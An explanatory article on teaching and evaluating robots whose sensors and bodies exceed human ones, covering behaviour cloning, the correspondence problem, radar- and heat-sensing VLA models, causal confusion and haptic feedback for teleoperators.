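# Teaching and overseeing robots whose senses and bodies exceed human ones

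## How robots learn from people, and why a different body matters

In robot learning from people, a robot acquires a skill from human examples, corrections and judgements instead of from a program that spells out every movement. This is useful because people who can fold a shirt can rarely write down, joint by joint, how a machine should fold it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that human experts can demonstrate a task even when they have no idea how to program it.

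These methods rest on the rarely stated assumption that the teacher can sense what the robot senses and move roughly as it moves. That is close enough to true for a two-armed robot folding laundry under a camera. It fails for a robot whose radar passes through cardboard, because the teacher lacks information the lesson needs, and for one whose joints turn without limit, because the teacher's body can't demonstrate all the movements.

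### Policies and how people train them

A policy is the function that turns a robot's observations into actions. It is written a = π(o), where π is the policy, o is an observation and a is an action. For a robot that pours coffee, o might be the current camera images and the angles of the arm's joints, and a might be the joint angles to move to next.

A demonstration is a recorded example of someone doing the task. People usually record demonstrations on real robots by teleoperation, controlling the robot remotely with hand controllers, a joystick or a small replica of its arm. *From Gameplay to Policy* (2026) calls this the predominant approach. The work can be dull. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. In *LocoManiLab*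 (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots, the log of each attempt contains the operator's commands to the controller, the robot's measured states, and images from the robot's viewpoint.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded observation. Take N recorded pairs (oᵢ, aᵢ) and a policy with adjustable parameters θ. The most common loss, the number that training drives down, is the average squared distance between what the demonstrator did and what the policy predicts:

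L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − π_θ(oᵢ)‖²

Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, gives the example of a person steering two robot arms to pour water from a pitcher into a glass. The model receives the images and joint angles from one moment in a recording of the task and predicts the next joint angles. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded angles. For discrete choices, such as whether the gripper is open or shut, a log loss measures the prediction error.

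Minimising the squared loss yields the mean of the training samples, as Osa and colleagues note. If half the demonstrators pass a vase on the left and half on the right, the best prediction under this loss is the average path, which runs straight into the vase. Many newer policies are trained with generative losses, which let them represent several alternatives at once and avoid this particular failure.

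Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration. The robot tries things, each step earns a numerical reward rₜ, and training changes the policy to increase the expected total, J(π) = E[Σₜ rₜ]. A robot learning to stack cups might earn 1 when the stack stands and 0 when it falls. A person still has to decide what earns the reward. Engineers often combine the two methods, starting with coarse demonstrations and refining by trial and error, because the demonstrations spare the robot many unproductive attempts.

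A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. For example, someone types "put the mug in the sink", and the model produces the arm movements. The model in *PRIME W0* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also takes in the robot's joint angles and gripper opening, and it outputs a short sequence of actions at a time.

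### How much of the data comes from people

Peng and colleagues, who describe their full recipe, used about 10,000 hours of robot data: 60% teleoperation, 30% recordings by people carrying handheld grippers fitted with cameras, and 10% simulation. A person therefore guided the movements by hand in about 90% of those hours.

The larger training recipes of 2026 rely less on robot data and more on recordings of people. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, report that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 trained first on more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings, then on roughly 10,000 further hours, of which over 7,200 came from the company's own robots. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model initially trained entirely on 50,000 hours of first-person human recordings, with robot demonstrations added later. Generalist, which announced *GEN-1* in April 2026, has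 a dataset of over half a million hours. It trained the base model on recordings of people wearing low-cost devices, without any robot data, and then needed about one hour of robot data for each new task. GEN-1 averaged 99% success on the company's test tasks, compared with 64% for the previous model.

Teleoperation has not shrunk in the meantime. In *具身智能训练场 机器人“上课”忙*, a report for China Youth Daily, 贾 (2026) counted more than 70 robot training grounds open in China by June 2026, with over 40 more planned or under construction. One site in Beijing can produce 180,000 hours of data a year, but a manager there said that 10,000 good hours could be worth more than a million repetitive ones. Potter understands that only a fraction of teleoperation data ends up helping.

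Simulation is the obvious alternative to real recordings. *SimFoundry* (2026) cites recent evidence that synthetic data can supplement or even replace them, while *From Gameplay to Policy* argues that simulated movements tend to be too uniform. Synthetic data can also be generated from human recordings. Ye and colleagues report that another 2026 model, Qwen-RobotManip, was trained on 38,100 hours of data, of which software generated 24,808 from 1,933 hours of first-person human video.

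Moving from teleoperation to wearable devices shifts the work of translating human motion into robot actions from the operator to software. A teleoperator translates live and by feel, so the log already contains robot actions. A recording of a person's bare hands has none, so software has to supply them, either by retargeting the motion to the robot's body or by training one model across many bodies. The field depends more on this translation as it draws more on recordings of people going about their day.

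### Demonstrator, corrector, evaluator

The demonstrator needs to sense enough of the scene to choose well in the moment and be able to produce the movement, whether with bare hands or through controls. Equipment limits both. Potter notes that operators often get no sense of touch from the object they are handling. Their fingertips are sensitive, but they can't feel the object while resting on a plastic trigger. Generalist attributes the slow, halting quality of teleoperated data to missing force feedback, delays and poor visibility. Remedies include control arms that push back, vibration at the fingertips and stereoscopic headsets.

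The corrector steps in while the robot acts, and the recorded takeover becomes training data. This is the most demanding of the three roles because the corrector needs everything the demonstrator needs, and must also notice trouble early enough to act and then recover from whatever posture the robot is in. If a gripper is slowly crushing a paper cup and the camera shows only the back of the gripper, even a willing and skilled corrector will intervene too late.

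The evaluator judges what the robot did by marking success or failure, giving a score, or saying which of two attempts was better. Evaluators need not be able to do the task themselves, just as many people who can't pole vault can tell whether a vaulter cleared the bar. This makes evaluation the natural fallback when a robot can move in ways its teacher cannot. But the evaluator still has to perceive whatever made the behaviour good or bad, and success on camera can mislead. Ye and colleagues warn that a score for task success alone can hide a grip that slipped or squeezed too hard.

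One person often fills several of these roles without noting it. In *LocoManiLab*, a simulated attempt ends automatically once it meets preset conditions, but on the physical robot the operator stops the recording when they judge the task complete. The operator is then both demonstrator and evaluator, and the dataset reflects that judgment.

### What counts as doing the same thing

Even if the teacher senses everything that matters, the question remains of which robot movement matches a given human one. Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn, who study imitation in animals and machines, named this the correspondence problem and have worked on its mathematics since 1998. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, they say that the imitator, whose body may be dissimilar, must find actions of its own that lead from a corresponding starting point through corresponding subgoals. These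 subgoals may be actions, states, or effects.

Their formal version uses two relations. Φ pairs states of the teacher with states of the robot, and Ψ pairs sequences of the teacher's actions with sequences of the robot's. Together they form a correspondence if, whenever state x pairs with state y and action sequence p pairs with action sequence q, the state the teacher reaches from x by doing p pairs with the state the robot reaches from y by doing q. In other words, corresponding actions from corresponding starting states lead to corresponding results. The pairing need not be one-to-one. A robot can nod without having the same number of neck joints as a person, and a robot without legs can copy a person's arm wave.

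Many correspondences will satisfy that condition, so the imitator also needs a measure of dissimilarity, d, and tries to keep its sum over the steps of the behaviour small. The choice of d largely determines what the imitator copies. Ignoring states gives mimicry, the copying of movements for their own sake, while ignoring actions gives what psychologists call emulation. If the behaviour counts as a single step, only the end result matters.

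Here "state" means the posture of the body and "effect" means what happens to objects, as in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms* by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues. Opening a jar illustrates the differences. A person grips the lid with five fingers and turns it 90 degrees, then lets go and regrips before each further turn. The lid comes off after four turns. The robot has a two-finger gripper on a wrist that can rotate without limit.

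Matching the actions of a person unscrewing a jar lid means making four 90-degree turns, with a fresh grip before each. But a two-finger gripper holds the lid less firmly than a five-fingered hand. If it slips and each turn moves the lid only 60 degrees, the robot will finish the movements with the lid still 120 degrees short of coming off. Matching the states means taking up the posture of the human hand, which a two-finger gripper cannot do, and the nearest pose it can manage may be a poor way to hold a lid. Matching the effect means getting the lid off. The sensible way for this robot to do that is one long continuous turn, which no human wrist could make and which looks nothing like the demonstration. The goal must also include keeping the glass intact and the jam inside, because the robot could get the lid off and still crack the jar and spill the jam.

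The effects a robot is meant to copy can conflict. Alissandrakis and colleagues recorded a person rearranging three blocks on a 50-centimetre square, then had simulated robots imitate the result from different starting positions. Suppose the person slides a block from the 10-centimetre mark to the 30-centimetre mark, and the robot's block starts at 20. The robot must stop at 40 to copy the displacement, but at 30 to copy the final position. They conclude that no imitation can satisfy every measure at once when the starting layouts differ. The researchers chose the measures in advance rather than having the system work out which one the person had in mind.

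Current training methods involve the same choice, usually implicitly. Roughly, behaviour cloning on teleoperated data matches actions, retargeting mostly matches postures, and reinforcement learning with a reward for the outcome matches effects. None of these is right in general. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn hold that whether a correspondence is good depends on the observer, who may be the teacher, the learner or a third party. For a robot that works for people, the observer should be a person who can tell a good result from a bad one.

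### When the robot has more

Let w be the state of the world, including the robot and the objects around it. The person observes oᴴ, the part of w that reaches them through their senses and equipment, and the robot observes oᴿ. Aᴴ is the set of movements the person can make or command through controls, and Aᴿ is the set the robot can make. The robot's policy maps oᴿ to an action in Aᴿ.

For a given task, the robot senses more than the human if two situations that call for different actions differ in the robot's observations, oᴿ, but look identical in the human's, oᴴ. It has a physical ability the human lacks if its set of actions, Aᴿ, contains a useful movement whose effect no action in the human's set, Aᴴ, can produce.

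| | Robot has less | Robot has more (the main subject) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | oᴿ lacks something in oᴴ. A person steers round an obstacle that the robot's camera does not show. | **oᴴ lacks something in oᴿ.** Radar reveals an object inside a closed box, and the person sees only the box. |
| Movement | Aᴿ lacks something in Aᴴ. Five fingers roll a lid; a two-finger gripper cannot. | **Aᴴ lacks something in Aᴿ.** A wrist spins a lid off in one continuous turn, which no person can demonstrate by hand. |

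A robot can fall into more than one category at once. For example, a robot with radar but no sense of touch senses more than its human teacher in some ways and less in others.

Osa and colleagues write that a human expert often has much richer information than the robot, but that a robot may also record some things more accurately and at a higher rate. Their example of a robot that senses less is the obstacle example in the table, where the robot can't sense the obstacle, so it learns the detour and repeats it when there is nothing to avoid. If the obstacle was there in half of the demonstrations and the person swerved 20 centimetres to avoid it each time, a policy cloned with the squared loss will swerve 10 centimetres every time, which is wrong in both situations.

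They warn that demonstrations can become suboptimal when the robot senses more than the person. Someone who guides a robot's arm by hand to show it a grasp may choose a poor one because they cannot see what the robot observes. Suppose the robot's observation consists of a part that the person shares and an extra part that the person lacks, and the shared part covers everything that guided the person's choice. Then neither the demonstrated actions nor their mean can depend on the extra part, so a policy trained by behaviour cloning that fits the data perfectly will ignore the extra sensor. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind does not help.

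Extra movements pose a similar problem, since a movement outside Aᴴ never appears in the recordings. Reinforcement learning can discover such movements, and can also find a use for the extra sensor, provided the reward reflects what matters. The evaluator then has to make sure that it does, but may be missing the same information as the demonstrator.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn imagine a bird that learns to copy a dog whistle. The copy is ultrasonic, so a human listener cannot hear it or judge how good it is. With equipment that shifts the sound into the audible range, the listener can judge the copy, but the judgment is only as reliable as the equipment.

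## A robot that finds objects in closed boxes by radar

A robot arm looking for an item in one of several closed cardboard boxes can see only the boxes with its camera. Millimetre-wave radar can help because its radio waves pass through cardboard and bounce off whatever is inside. *OmniVLA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a VLA this kind of radar, along with an infrared camera for heat and six microphones. *MuseVLA* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, applied the idea to a robot hand and had the model select a sensor for each task. Both robots learned from demonstrations by people, who have no radar sense.

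### From radar echo to coloured picture

A radar has several antennas. Each antenna k records the strength of the echo, Aₖ, and its phase, ψₖ, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle. An echo from one side reaches some antennas slightly later than others, so the phases differ. A technique called beamforming uses those differences to work out where the echo came from. For each candidate direction, with horizontal angle θ and vertical angle φ, software computes the lag that an echo from there would have at each antenna:

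Φₖ = (2π/λ)(xₖ cos φ sin θ + yₖ sin φ)

Here λ is the wavelength and (xₖ, yₖ) is the antenna's position. The software removes the lag from each recording, adds the recordings together and converts the size of the sum to decibels (j is the square root of −1):

I(θ, φ) = 20 log₁₀ |Σₖ Aₖ e^(j(ψₖ − Φₖ))|

MuseVLA's radar works at 60 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 5 millimetres. If four antennas sit in a row, 2.5 millimetres apart, and an object is 30 degrees to one side, its echo travels an extra 1.25 millimetres, a quarter of a wavelength, from each antenna to the next. The four signals therefore have phase lags of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The software tests a direction by removing the lags an echo from there would have, then adding the signals. When it tests straight ahead, there are no lags to remove and the four signals cancel out. When it tests 30 degrees, the signals line up and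 add to four times the strength of one. Repeating this over a grid of directions gives a heatmap that is bright where the echoes come from.

The heatmap then has to line up with the camera image. Guo and colleagues rotate and crop it once, during setup. Next, a vision-language model (GPT-4o) takes the instruction and the camera image and outputs a phrase such as "cardboard boxes", and a segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to those objects. The last step blends the two images:

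I_overlay = M ⊙ (α I_radar + (1 − α) I_camera) + (1 − M) ⊙ I_camera

The mask M is 1 on the boxes and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and α sets how much of the heatmap to use. Guo and colleagues set α to 1, so the heatmap replaces the boxes in the photograph and leaves the rest unchanged. The policy receives a picture of a table with one box a different colour from the others. Because this picture is still close to an ordinary photograph, the team could reuse a vision encoder trained on ordinary images and needed little radar data.

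### Choosing a sensor

OmniVLA's designers choose which sensors to feed in. In MuseVLA, the model chooses in a first pass by outputting a symbol for heat, sound, radar or no extra sensor, along with a short description of what to look at. For "Pick up the hot mug" it should output the heat symbol and "the mugs". The description covers all the mugs because the heat reading is needed to tell which one is hot. Software builds an overlay from the chosen sensor alone and adds it to the input, and the same model then generates the hand's movements.

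Liu and colleagues trained OmniVLA on 720 teleoperated episodes, which operators recorded with sensor gloves. The model picked the right sensor in all 200 test samples from its training tasks. The table shows success on the box task, for which OmniVLA had 200 demonstrations.

| Input to the policy | OmniVLA, 25 trials | MuseVLA, 24 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 8% | 20.8% |
| Camera and raw heatmaps | 68% | 33.3% |
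| Camera and the raw heatmap of the selected sensor | not tested | 66.7% |
| Camera and overlay | 84% | 87.5% |

The radar clearly helps, but two of OmniVLA's figures need careful reading. The camera-only policy succeeded in 8% of trials, and much of that failure was clumsiness, since a policy that opened boxes competently would do better by luck. Guo and colleagues gave half a point for choosing the right box and half for opening a box properly, and the camera-only average of 0.34 works out to 2 full successes, 13 half successes and 10 trials with neither. The gap between 68% and 84% is only four trials, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

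A follow-up test gives stronger evidence for overlays. Guo and colleagues trained policies on a mixture of tasks, then swapped cardboard boxes for foam ones and gave each policy 25 new demonstrations. The policy with overlays chose the right box 92% of the time, compared with 52% for the policy with raw sensor images.

MuseVLA succeeded in 83.3% of heat trials and 58.3% of sound trials, and averaged 76.4% across the three senses. In the sound trials, the hand struggled to grip soft cloth. In a longer task, the robot had to find the occupied box by radar, open it and then pick out a drink by temperature. It found the right box in all 12 attempts and completed the whole task in 9.

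### How did the operator know which box to open?

Neither team says what the operators knew. MuseVLA's appendix describes how the heatmaps are built and aligned and shows example runs, but it doesn't cover this.

A policy trained to imitate someone whose choices have nothing to do with the radar will ignore the radar. These policies clearly used it, so the choices in the training data must have correlated with what was in the boxes. The operators may have packed the boxes themselves, heard the answer from a colleague, or seen the heatmap on a screen. They may also have guessed, with the team discarding the recordings in which they guessed wrong. It seems most likely that they packed the boxes, since somebody has to put the item in before each recording, but this is a guess.

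The same gap appears in work on heat. For *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 600 teleoperated demonstrations. Some used two identical bottles, one holding water at about 60°C and the other at about 20°C. The paper says the operator "visually monitors the workspace", which would not reveal the hot bottle. Whoever filled the bottles presumably knew which one it was. With a filter that blocks unsafe movements, the policy picked the requested bottle in 42% of trials using the camera alone and 86% with thermal images added.

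### Two boxes

An example shows how much the operator's knowledge matters. An object is equally likely to be in the left or right box, and the radar points to the correct one 95% of the time. The robot learns to imitate an operator from unlimited recordings. The table shows how often its first choice is right under a policy that takes the likelier action and under one that samples actions in the proportions it learned, as generative policies do.

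| Where the demonstrations come from | Takes the likelier box | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Operator guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Operator always opens left first | 50% | 50% |
| Someone tells the operator the answer | 95% | 90.5% |
| Operator follows a radar display | 95% | 95% |
| Operator guesses, and the team keeps only correct first choices | 95% | 90.5% |

When the operator guesses, they open the right-hand box in half the recordings where the radar points left, so the policy learns nothing from the radar. When the operator knows the answer, they open the left box in 95% of those recordings. A policy that samples will then go against the radar 5% of the time, so it opens the correct box 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time. An operator who follows the display makes more mistakes than one who knows the answer, but teaches a sampling policy slightly better, because the robot can reproduce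 the operator's rule exactly.

An operator who opens the left box and then, if that is empty, the right one always finds the object, after 1.5 openings on average. A policy that uses the radar needs 1.05. An evaluator who marks only whether the robot found the object would score them equally. Discarding recordings doesn't help either, because if the team keeps only those in which the first box opened held the object, every remaining recording shows the operator opening the left box.

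Liu and colleagues also found a way to avoid the operator's problem. They took existing camera recordings of people and robots handling objects, inserted a word such as "hot" into the instruction, and added a matching colour to the object that the demonstrator had picked up. The demonstrator did not need to know the temperature, because software made up a reading that agreed with the choice. After the robot was trained on 9,600 such episodes, its success rate on unfamiliar radar tasks rose from 25% to 68.8%. The method works only to the extent that real readings resemble the made-up ones.

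### When a clone can match its teacher

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when a learner can safely clone a teacher who senses different things. An unobserved confounder affects both the teacher's action and the outcome but is missing from the learner's data. In their example, a drone filming motorway traffic records speeds and positions but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the driver always earns the full reward of 1, while the clone averages 0.5.

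Their test uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They delete the arrows that leave the action and hold fixed some set of things the learner can observe. If nothing then connects the action to the outcome, a clone that uses that set will do as well as the teacher. In other words, anything else that influenced the teacher must not be linked to the outcome by a separate route. If no such set exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee that a clone will match the teacher, although the numbers in the data sometimes can. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the question to several actions in a row, with the example of a driver who hears car horns that the learner cannot.

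The operator who knows where the object is fails this test, because the location affects both the operator's choice and the outcome, and a radar that is right 95% of the time doesn't fully account for it. The clone therefore falls short of the operator's 100%. The operator who guesses passes, because a mental coin toss affects the outcome only through the choice of box, so the clone is guaranteed to match the operator's 50%. That is the wrong guarantee for a robot with better senses than its teacher, because the radar was meant to help it do better than the teacher.

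Etesami and Geiger (2020), in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, separate what the demonstrator senses, what the recording equipment senses and what the learner senses. If the relation between the first two is known, simple equations can sometimes recover the demonstrator's rule. Take the operator who knows the answer. The operator opens left with the radar pointing left in 47.5% of recordings, and opens left with the radar pointing right in 2.5%. Let p be the share of recordings in which the object is on the left and the operator opens left, and q the share in which it is on the right and the operator opens left:

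0.95p + 0.05q = 0.475
0.05p + 0.95q = 0.025

The solution is p = 0.5 and q = 0, so this operator never opens an empty box. The robot can then aim to do the same, using its best estimate of where the object is. For the guessing operator, the same calculation gives p = q = 0.25, as a coin toss would, and better mathematics could not recover a rule that the operator wasn't following.

### When the teacher knows more

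In simulation, the teacher can have complete information about the scene. *HEARTH* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned 90 everyday objects with a camera and a thermal camera and put them into simulated scenes. A scripted expert produced 1,200 demonstrations, using the simulator's record of where each object was and which one was the target. The policy received only images, the robot's state and the instruction.

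Two of the three tasks involved identical-looking objects at different temperatures. The success rate was 35% without thermal images and 75% with them. In every failed run the team inspected on those two tasks, the policy with thermal images chose the right object but ran out of time, for example because it never let go. The script could teach the policy to use a thermal camera without sensing heat itself. It only had to choose the correct object, and the policy could predict that choice using the thermal image. The evidence comes only from simulation, which used the same objects in training and testing and did not model how heat spreads.

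Without a sensor that carries the teacher's extra knowledge, cloning can produce behaviour that neither the teacher nor a sensible learner would choose. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a learner in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The learner can see only one step ahead, so it should pick a direction, walk to that end and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the teacher went left and right equally often, so the clone steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. With ten steps to each end, the sensible strategy takes an average of 19 steps, while a clone that wanders until it sees one end and then heads straight for the goal averages 91.

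### When an extra input makes things worse

An extra sensor can do harm, not just be ignored by the policy. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy cloned from images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recordings very well, but on the road the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

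They cite a driving experiment by other researchers that showed the same pattern. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it. But when driving, the policy with the path covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Low prediction error on recordings is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses a new sensor properly.

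Radar could cause the same problem. Suppose the robot's metal arm shows up in the heatmap as it reaches for a box. In the recordings, the box the operator is about to open would then light up just before the lid moves. A policy could learn to open whichever box the arm is near and ignore the fainter echo from inside. This case is hypothetical, but MuseVLA's results show that extra sensor images can hurt performance. With raw heatmaps from every sensor, the policy chose the right object in 91.7% of trials and handled it correctly in 33.3%. With only the relevant heatmap, the figures were 93.1% and 59.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise from the irrelevant sensors, but the experiment doesn't distinguish this from causal confusion.

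Large pretrained models still rely on such shortcuts. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), two vision-language-action models (VLAs) still completed 69.1% and 51.7% of tasks on a standard simulated benchmark after the researchers removed the instruction. *PerturBot* (2026) describes grippers that close without grasping anything and then lift as usual. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that readings from the robot's joints can lead policies to underuse the camera.

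As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one policy that can run on any subset of its inputs, then trying different subsets and keeping the one that earns the most reward. This took tens of trial runs on two simple control tasks. A cruder check for the boxes would be to swap their radar readings and see whether the robot changes its choice, which would catch a policy that ignores the radar.

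### Would a display solve the problem?

With OmniVLA and MuseVLA, a screen is a good way to show the operator the radar data. Both systems turn radar into a picture before the policy receives it, so the operator could look at exactly the same picture. People can evidently read these heatmaps, since Liu and colleagues align theirs with the camera by picking out matching landmarks by hand. The task is also slow, and the operator needs only one fact from the screen.

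Operators don't have to read the display perfectly. If they misread it at random 10% of the time, a policy that takes the more likely action still follows the radar and is right 95% of the time. But the policy will learn a mistake that every operator makes, such as mistaking the glare from a strip of metal tape for an object inside the box.

Heat is just as easy to display, because a thermal camera already produces a picture, but objects close to room temperature have little contrast in it. Yu and colleagues report that their cold bottle was harder to locate in dim light for this reason, and an operator looking at the same image would have the same difficulty. Sound hardly needs a display, though a heatmap could help an operator locate a ringing phone under a pile of clothes.

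In *Seeing the Invisible*, Son and Zhang (2026) put a gamma-ray detector on a four-legged robot. Radiation is harder to locate because the detector gives only one number at the robot's position, so software has to infer the direction of the source from a series of readings along the robot's path. The software then paints a fake wall on that side of the camera image, and a navigation policy with no radiation training steers around it. In simulated tests on two benchmarks, the robot responded to the wall as intended in 84.9% and 83.2% of cases, and the share of journeys that reached their goal fell by 6.8 and 7.9 percentage points.

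An operator could steer by the same wall, but would be relying on the software's inference, which was 85.7% accurate in tests on 14 short runs with the real robot. In another run, a box shielded the source and the wall appeared only after the count had surged, so the peak reading fell only from 149 to 137 counts per second. An operator watching that display would also have turned too late. They would not notice the mistake afterwards, whereas someone who opens the wrong box finds it empty.

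A display also has to give the operator information as often as the task requires. One glance at a heatmap is enough to choose a box, but an operator closing a gripper on a paper cup needs to know the contact force throughout the squeeze while also watching the cup.

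## Teaching touch when the operator cannot feel the contact

A robot closing its gripper on a paper cup can sense the contact in two ways. Force sensing, at the wrist or in the joint motors, measures the overall push or twist on the arm. Tactile sensing, in the fingertips, detects local details of the contact, such as where the cup presses on the pad and whether it is starting to slide. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in a survey of 53 robot-learning methods that use one or both.

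People can sense touch, though not radar, but as Potter noted, teleoperation equipment often fails to convey it to them. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) write in *HapCompass* that touch readings often enter the data only as "a passive byproduct of vision-driven actions". If an operator loosens the grip only once the cup visibly buckles, a policy cloned from the recording will also loosen it only then, even though the force reading rose earlier. A robot that imitates a guessing operator ignores its radar in the same way.

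Sight is a poor substitute for touch. Kota, Reardon and Colgate's *The Missing Touch* (2026) cites experiments in which people with anaesthetised fingertips gripped objects much too hard, dropped them more often and relied more on their eyes. It argues that operators have a similar problem even when the rig pushes back on their hand, because they can't tell from a push on the whole finger where on the fingertip the contact is.

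### Giving the operator a fingertip

Kota and colleagues built a simple test rig that relays contact to the operator's fingertip. The operator moves a leader device up, down, forward and back with one finger, and a follower device copies the movement. Motors push back on the operator when the follower meets resistance. The follower's finger is a soft gel pad, and a camera behind it films how objects dent the gel. The operator's fingertip rests on a display of 32 small domes, 3 millimetres apart, which inflate by up to about a millimetre. Thirty times a second, software compares the gel image with one taken before contact and inflates the domes that correspond to the dented areas.

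The study compared four conditions: no domes, all domes inflating together on any contact, the upper and lower halves inflating separately, and all 32 domes inflating independently. The force feedback stayed on throughout, and a monitor blocked the operator's view of the task. In one task, 12 people had to press one of two buttons a centimetre apart with a robot finger wide enough to press both. In the other, 10 people rolled a peg forward to a stop and back.

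Each participant also did the task blindfolded with a bare finger strapped to the follower, which gave a natural path to compare with the teleoperated one. Dynamic time warping measures the difference between the two paths. It matches their points in order, allowing one path to run faster or slower than the other, and adds up the distances between matched points. The table compares results with 32 independent domes to results with no domes.

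| | Completion time | Deviation from bare-finger paths |
|---|---|---|
| Operators pressing buttons | 46% less | 77% less |
| Operators rolling the peg | 33% less | 28% less |
| Policies rolling the peg | 29% less | 31% less |

More detail did not always help. In the button task, controlling 32 domes independently was not reliably better than controlling them as two halves, and some participants found the halves easier to read. A small button inflated only a few domes in the detailed version but half the display in the coarse one. Detail was more useful with the peg. Inflating every dome at once added little, probably because the force feedback already pressed the operator's fingertip evenly, but the detailed pattern showed how far the peg had rolled across the finger, so operators could reposition the finger well and finish in fewer strokes.

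For the last row of the table, the team fine-tuned two copies of π0.5, a pretrained VLA, on 91 peg-rolling demonstrations each. One set came from operators with the domes off and the other from operators with all 32 working. Both policies received the gel images, so they differed only in what the operators had felt. The policy trained on demonstrations with the domes working took 13 attempts to reach 12 successes, and the other took 19. Two equally reliable policies would differ by that much about one time in nine, so the evidence that the first policy is more reliable is weaker than the evidence that it is faster.

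Most operators can see the robot, but these could not. The experiment therefore shows that fingertip feedback improves demonstrations when operators have no other feedback, but it is weak evidence of how much fingertip feedback adds to a good camera view.

### Operators who can also see

In *HapticWorld*, Peng, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on recordings of a real arm to predict both the next camera image and the torque in each joint. The operator moves a physical leader arm while watching the predicted video and feeling the predicted torque. For comparison, the team turned off the torque feedback to the operator but kept the torque values in the recordings. When the operator could feel the torque, the resulting policies succeeded on the real robot in 19 of 20 attempts at opening a microwave, 19 at wiping a whiteboard and 16 at tipping a box upright. Without that feedback,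 they succeeded in 14, 5 and 6.

That is a large effect from feedback to the operator alone, but it would probably be smaller on a real robot, where the whiteboard stops the eraser however hard the operator pushes. Nothing stops the eraser in the video model, and an operator who can't feel the board may command movements that were not in the model's training data.

Tan and colleagues tested a ring that costs about $140 to make, using a real robot. The ring vibrates unevenly, which feels like a pull, and a small motor turns the pull to match the direction of the force on the robot's fingers. Two experienced operators used the robot to push a fragile wooden key into a tight lock. They succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts by sight alone, 14 of 20 with vibration that gave only the strength of the contact, and all 20 with vibration that also gave its direction.

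Ordinary controller vibration worked well for the key task, with 18 successes in 20 attempts, though the controllers also tracked the hand more steadily. It did not help four novices push dry spaghetti through rice around hidden blocks. They succeeded in 17 of 40 attempts with vibration and 23 of 40 without it. From a buzz, the operator can tell that the spaghetti has hit something, but not which way to move.

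Finally, the team trained one policy on ten key demonstrations with directional feedback and another on ten with controller vibration. The first succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and the second in 6 of 10, but ten attempts each are too few to settle much. A more informative difference is that only the first policy shifted the gripper in response to contact forces. Both policies had touch readings as input, but the second seems not to have learned how to use them.

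A rig can return force to the operator without a force sensor. *LocoPilot* (2026) estimates the force from the current in the robot's motors and pushes back through the leader arm. *PAPRLE (Plug-And-Play Robotic Limb Environment)* (2025) uses an even simpler signal, the difference between where the operator told the robot to go and where it went.

### Force hidden in position commands

That difference carries information about force because most low-cost arms take positions as commands. The controller behaves roughly like a spring between the commanded position, xᶜ, and the position the arm has reached, xᵉ. In free space the arm gets to where it was told to go. When something blocks it, the arm keeps pushing with a force of about

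F ≈ K(xᶜ − xᵉ)

where K is the stiffness of the spring. Suppose K is 1 newton per millimetre and a microwave's door button needs 8 newtons. The operator moves the leader arm 8 millimetres past the surface of the button, while the robot's finger rests on the surface until the button gives. A policy that clones the reached positions learns to bring the finger to the surface and stop there. The gap is then zero, so the finger touches the button without pressing it.

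In *Mind the Gap*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on low-cost arms whose policies received no force, touch or motor-current readings. They trained policies in three ways on recordings of both positions. The table gives successes out of 20 with π0, the predecessor of π0.5.

| Positions the policy receives | Positions it predicts | Microwave button | Plug, holes visible | Plug, holes hidden | Wiping a surface clean |
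|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | Reached | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reached | Commanded | 18 | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| Reached and commanded | Commanded | 20 | 19 | 16 | 18 |

A policy that clones the operator's commands, rather than the positions the robot reached, can press the button. It can also insert the plug when the socket's holes are visible, because it reproduces the operator's grip. The operator commands the fingers to close further than the plug allows, which holds it firmly. A policy that clones the width the fingers reached holds the plug too loosely, and it slips.

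With the holes hidden behind the plug, the policy also has to tell whether the prongs are sliding in or jammed against the faceplate. The policy that received only the positions the robot reached often pushed hard while the plug was still misaligned. Adding the commanded positions lets the policy compare the two, and a jammed plug lags further behind its commanded position than one that is sliding in.

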